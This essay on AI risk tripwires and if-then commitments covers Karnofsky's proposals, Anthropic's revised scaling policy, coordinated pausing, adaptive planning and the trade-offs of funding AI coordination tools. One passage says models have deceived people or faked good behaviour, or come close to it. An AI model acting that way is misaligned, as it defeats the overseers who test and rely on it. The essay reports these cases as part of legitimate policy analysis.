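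His main example involves someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The tripwire is an AI model that could give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then offer the model only where even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that could not do this should not keep the model at all.

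People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule, because it requires protections once the model arrives and little more than testing until then.

The most direct test would be to let amateurs release a weapon, which nobody can do safely, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. One remedy is to leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) describes another, the *limit eval*, which is the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could rule out the danger, so the developer should assume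 that the model is dangerous.

Karnofsky reserves tripwires for threats that could plausibly cause tens of billions of dollars in damage and that need protections that are difficult to implement. If a protection is easy to implement, developers can adopt it early.

### Plans that expect to change

Adaptive planning comes from fields such as transport and flood control. *Dynamic Adaptive Planning* (Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel, 2019) describes a method in which planners set goals, draft an initial plan and list the conditions it needs to succeed. They then look for ways the plan could fail. A partly fictitious plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, for example, could fail if KLM, which operates more than half of the scheduled flights there, moved many of them to Paris. The planners guard against some failures immediately. For those that remain uncertain, they choose signposts to watch and *triggers*,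 the levels or events that call for a response.

The table applies their main categories to a government that is paying for AI inspection tools.

| Part of the plan | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial action | Pursue the goal now | Fund tools that check what data centres are running |
| Hedging action | Insure against a doubtful assumption | Fund network defences too |
| Shaping action | Change outside conditions | Offer to host a joint exercise for American and Chinese engineers |
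| Trigger | Say when to respond | The computation needed for a dangerous ability falls tenfold |
| Corrective action | Adjust the plan after bad news | Move money from checking computation to testing models |
| Capitalising action | Use good news | Propose a real inspection after a successful exercise |
| Reassessment | Replace a plan that no longer makes sense | Start again if small groups can train the most dangerous models |

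*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) applies a related method to long-term water management in the Rhine Delta. According to the news site Transformer, some AI researchers want a similar blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses.

An adaptive plan can respond to good news as well as danger, and its makers expect to revise it. That flexibility is useful when AI changes quickly, but it also makes it easier for them to drop a planned response they find inconvenient.

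### Do triggers hold when they become expensive?

Anthropic's experience suggests that companies stick to triggers when the promised response isn't too burdensome. Anthropic published the first policy with such triggers in 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that followed with similar policies. Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, though a clause let it relax its protections if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause and separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

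*Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) gives three reasons. Governments had acted slowly, one company might be unable to provide the strictest protections alone, and the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

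Karnofsky (2026) adds a more troubling reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have required a very costly slowdown, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

He thinks commitments work best when the target is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's goal of resisting jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules) needed work from many busy departments, and making the target public helped secure that work. The goal of protecting models from the most capable state spies would have required a pause of perhaps several years, and it mostly left staff choosing between small improvements and projects unlikely to succeed.

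One of the critics in LessWrong's discussion of Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can rewrite it at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly through regulation. His 2024 paper includes an escape clause, but outsiders who relied on the employees' assurances have good reason to trust the next promise less.

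Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Later events partly contradict this, since OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 and Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models that November. But OpenAI released Astra within four weeks, and a security breach had contributed to the delay. Anthropic's announcement was about releases, and pausing those is a smaller sacrifice than pausing development.

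A tripwire that nobody wrote down is even easier to ignore. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes rules that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI seemed to deceive people or fake good behaviour. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. Such examples are easy to choose with hindsight, but if a rule had been written down, someone would at least have had to explain why it no longer applied.

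### Pausing together

A company would lose less by pausing if its competitors paused too. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and releasing it. Other developers would be told and would stop similar work. Everyone would resume only after the developer had investigated the danger and added adequate protections.

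Public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or a law could get companies to follow such a scheme. Alaga and Schuett prefer a law eventually but think a shared auditor is a promising compromise. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could be that auditor, ARC Evals, which is now METR. METR has since begun work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company appears to have agreed to stop if the other's model proves dangerous.

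A company might break a contract to pause. If a three-month pause would cost it $3 billion and the penalty is $1 billion, it saves $2 billion by breaking the contract. An agreement between competitors could also violate antitrust law, which is one reason to work through an auditor. Companies that are behind might welcome a false alarm because it would give them time to catch up.

False alarms would also be common if any single test could stop everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each test four models a year, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a danger. The chance of at least one needless pause in a year is:

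1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If a second, independent test with the same error rate has to confirm the first, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But the second test takes time and might miss a real danger that the first one found.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* extends if-then commitments to states, which would act once an AI system reached an agreed danger level. One objection is that countries would race to that level and hope to stop there. They could stop reliably only if inspectors were already at work when the first model reached it, so countries would have to start setting up inspections long before then.

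### Four strategies and the signals that favour them

A government can speed up coordination tools, slow dangerous capabilities, rely on simpler agreements that need no AI, or build defences that need no agreement. Most governments would combine these, and signals can show which should get additional funding.

| Strategy | Reading of the signals that favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up coordination tools | Rivals hold joint exercises or share the cost of tools, and the danger is years away | Governments may never use the tools |
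| Slow dangerous capabilities | A threshold is near, and only a few developers could cross it soon | One developer that refuses can defeat the effort |
| Simpler agreements | The danger is months away and rivals are talking, but no shared tool has passed a test | They usually cover less and are harder to check |
| Defences without agreement | Open-weight models are catching up, or rivals refuse even a joint exercise | Attackers adapt, and some dangers have no good defence |

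A simpler agreement could require governments to warn each other about AI accidents, as the convention adopted after Chernobyl does for nuclear accidents. Defences include fixing software flaws before attackers find them and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Forethought generally prefers speeding up protective tools to slowing dangerous ones, partly because almost everyone can support a useful tool. Slowing a technology creates opponents, and other developers may build it anyway. This argument is weaker when only two or three companies are near a threshold, because few others could build it.

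Here are two complete rules, with invented details. The first responds to good news:

> If American and Chinese engineers each hide at least 20 training runs in a mock data centre by 31 December 2027, and each side finds at least 18 of the other's, the host government will propose a check on a real data centre within 60 days. It will also release $50 million already set aside for equipment. One expert from each country and a third whom both accept will judge the result. If the exercise fails or does not take place by the deadline, the money will go to network defence.

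The second responds to danger:

> If a developer or a government testing institute announces that it cannot rule out that a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new biological weapon, the government will act within 14 days. It will ban publication of the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) and allow only approved laboratories to use its advanced biology abilities. The same limits will apply to any model that does as well on the same tests. An already funded laboratory trial will start within 30 days. The limits will end after six months unless an independent panel renews them.

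Under the first rule, both outcomes lead to a decision, so a failed exercise is still useful. The second rule applies while the evidence is still uncertain, because proof may come too late, but it limits the harm from a false alarm. A developer could keep selling access to most of the model's other abilities, so it would have less reason to hide that the model had crossed the threshold than under a full pause. But the government could not enforce these limits on foreign developers, so it would still need defences.

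### The case against speeding up coordination tools

Work on coordination tools could speed up AI in general and so bring the dangers closer. Forethought replies that a tool such as an automated negotiator is peripheral to core AI progress. It thinks the net effect is probably very small, because the tool might attract investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from more central work. Forethought accepts that automating research in one field could help to automate it in others, and would count that as a drawback. Software that applies existing models to inspection records seems fairly safe in this respect. Training a new model to reason better about rival governments would be harder to separate from general progress.

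People can also coordinate to do harm. A mediator that keeps secrets for two governments could do the same for companies fixing prices or officers planning a coup. Forethought acknowledges this risk and notes that small groups with clear interests often coordinate more easily than the public. It replies that society needs better coordination to resist such groups, and that people will almost certainly build these tools anyway, with less care if cautious developers stay out. The second reply is a better argument for shaping the tools than for speeding them up, since there is less need to speed up something that people will build anyway.

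Forethought therefore favours particular designs. In one, an AI facilitator interviews 3 to 300 people, maps where they disagree and proposes terms that most could accept. If everyone can see the process, conspirators have little use for it. "Charter tech" would examine a constitution or treaty for rules that someone could exploit to seize power. It is safer if everyone has it, because a would-be autocrat could use it to find the weaknesses first. Another design would let an AI system compare an institution's confidential records with its public statements and report discrepancies without revealing the records. Forethought thinks this might have prevented wrongful prosecutions in the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to hundreds of them.

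Confidential verification is harder to make safe because arms inspectors and conspirators both want secrecy. A partial solution would be to offer its strongest versions only to bodies with a public mandate, and to publish each agreement's existence and purpose while keeping the evidence secret.

Finally, a tool may give one side an advantage. Forethought expects expensive tools to favour wealthy users by default, and diplomats to adopt them more slowly than businesses. Better information for one rival can even prevent a deal, as in the bargaining example where one side learned privately that it was stronger. Funders could reduce this risk by paying for tools that both sides receive at the same time, or that a neutral body runs. They should be warier of funding private negotiation coaches, which companies will build for paying customers anyway.

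### Actions that need no trigger

Waiting for a signal makes sense only if the signal could change the decision. A simple rule is to act when:

probability of the danger × harm prevented > cost of acting

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delaying a powerful model would cost $10 billion in lost benefits and prevent $50 billion of damage if the danger is real. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 20 per cent, so a signal that raises the estimate from 10 to 30 per cent changes the decision. Securing hospital networks might cost $100 million and prevent $20 billion of damage, which is worthwhile above 0.5 per cent. If everyone's estimate is already higher than that, waiting for a signal only delays the protection.

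Several actions probably pass this test whichever capability is ahead:

- **Ordinary computer security** at AI companies, hospitals and power suppliers protects against human attackers too. Karnofsky now worries that Anthropic's focus on a few special measures to stop theft of its models came at the expense of many small, dull improvements.
- **Screening orders for synthetic DNA** makes biological attacks harder with or without AI.
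- **Standing laboratory trials**, with money and volunteers ready before each major model appears, would produce results sooner than trials that start from nothing.
- **Small joint experiments**, such as the mock data centre or a forecasting contest on diplomats' questions, are useful even if the tools fail, because funders learn what to stop paying for.
- **An agreement to report AI accidents** needs no new technology and gives governments practice at dealing with each other.
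- **Prepared responses**, including draft laws, contracts and reserved money, save time after any trigger. Walker and colleagues make this preparation part of the plan itself.

These actions still use money and skilled people, and a long enough list would leave little for anything else. Karnofsky is unsure whether even Anthropic's success against jailbreaks was worth the effort. A useful test is whether an action would be worthwhile if the expected signal never came. A full AI inspectorate would fail that test, because its staff would have little to do if rivals never reached an agreement. A government could reasonably wait for the signal before hiring inspectors, but it could design their equipment and training now.
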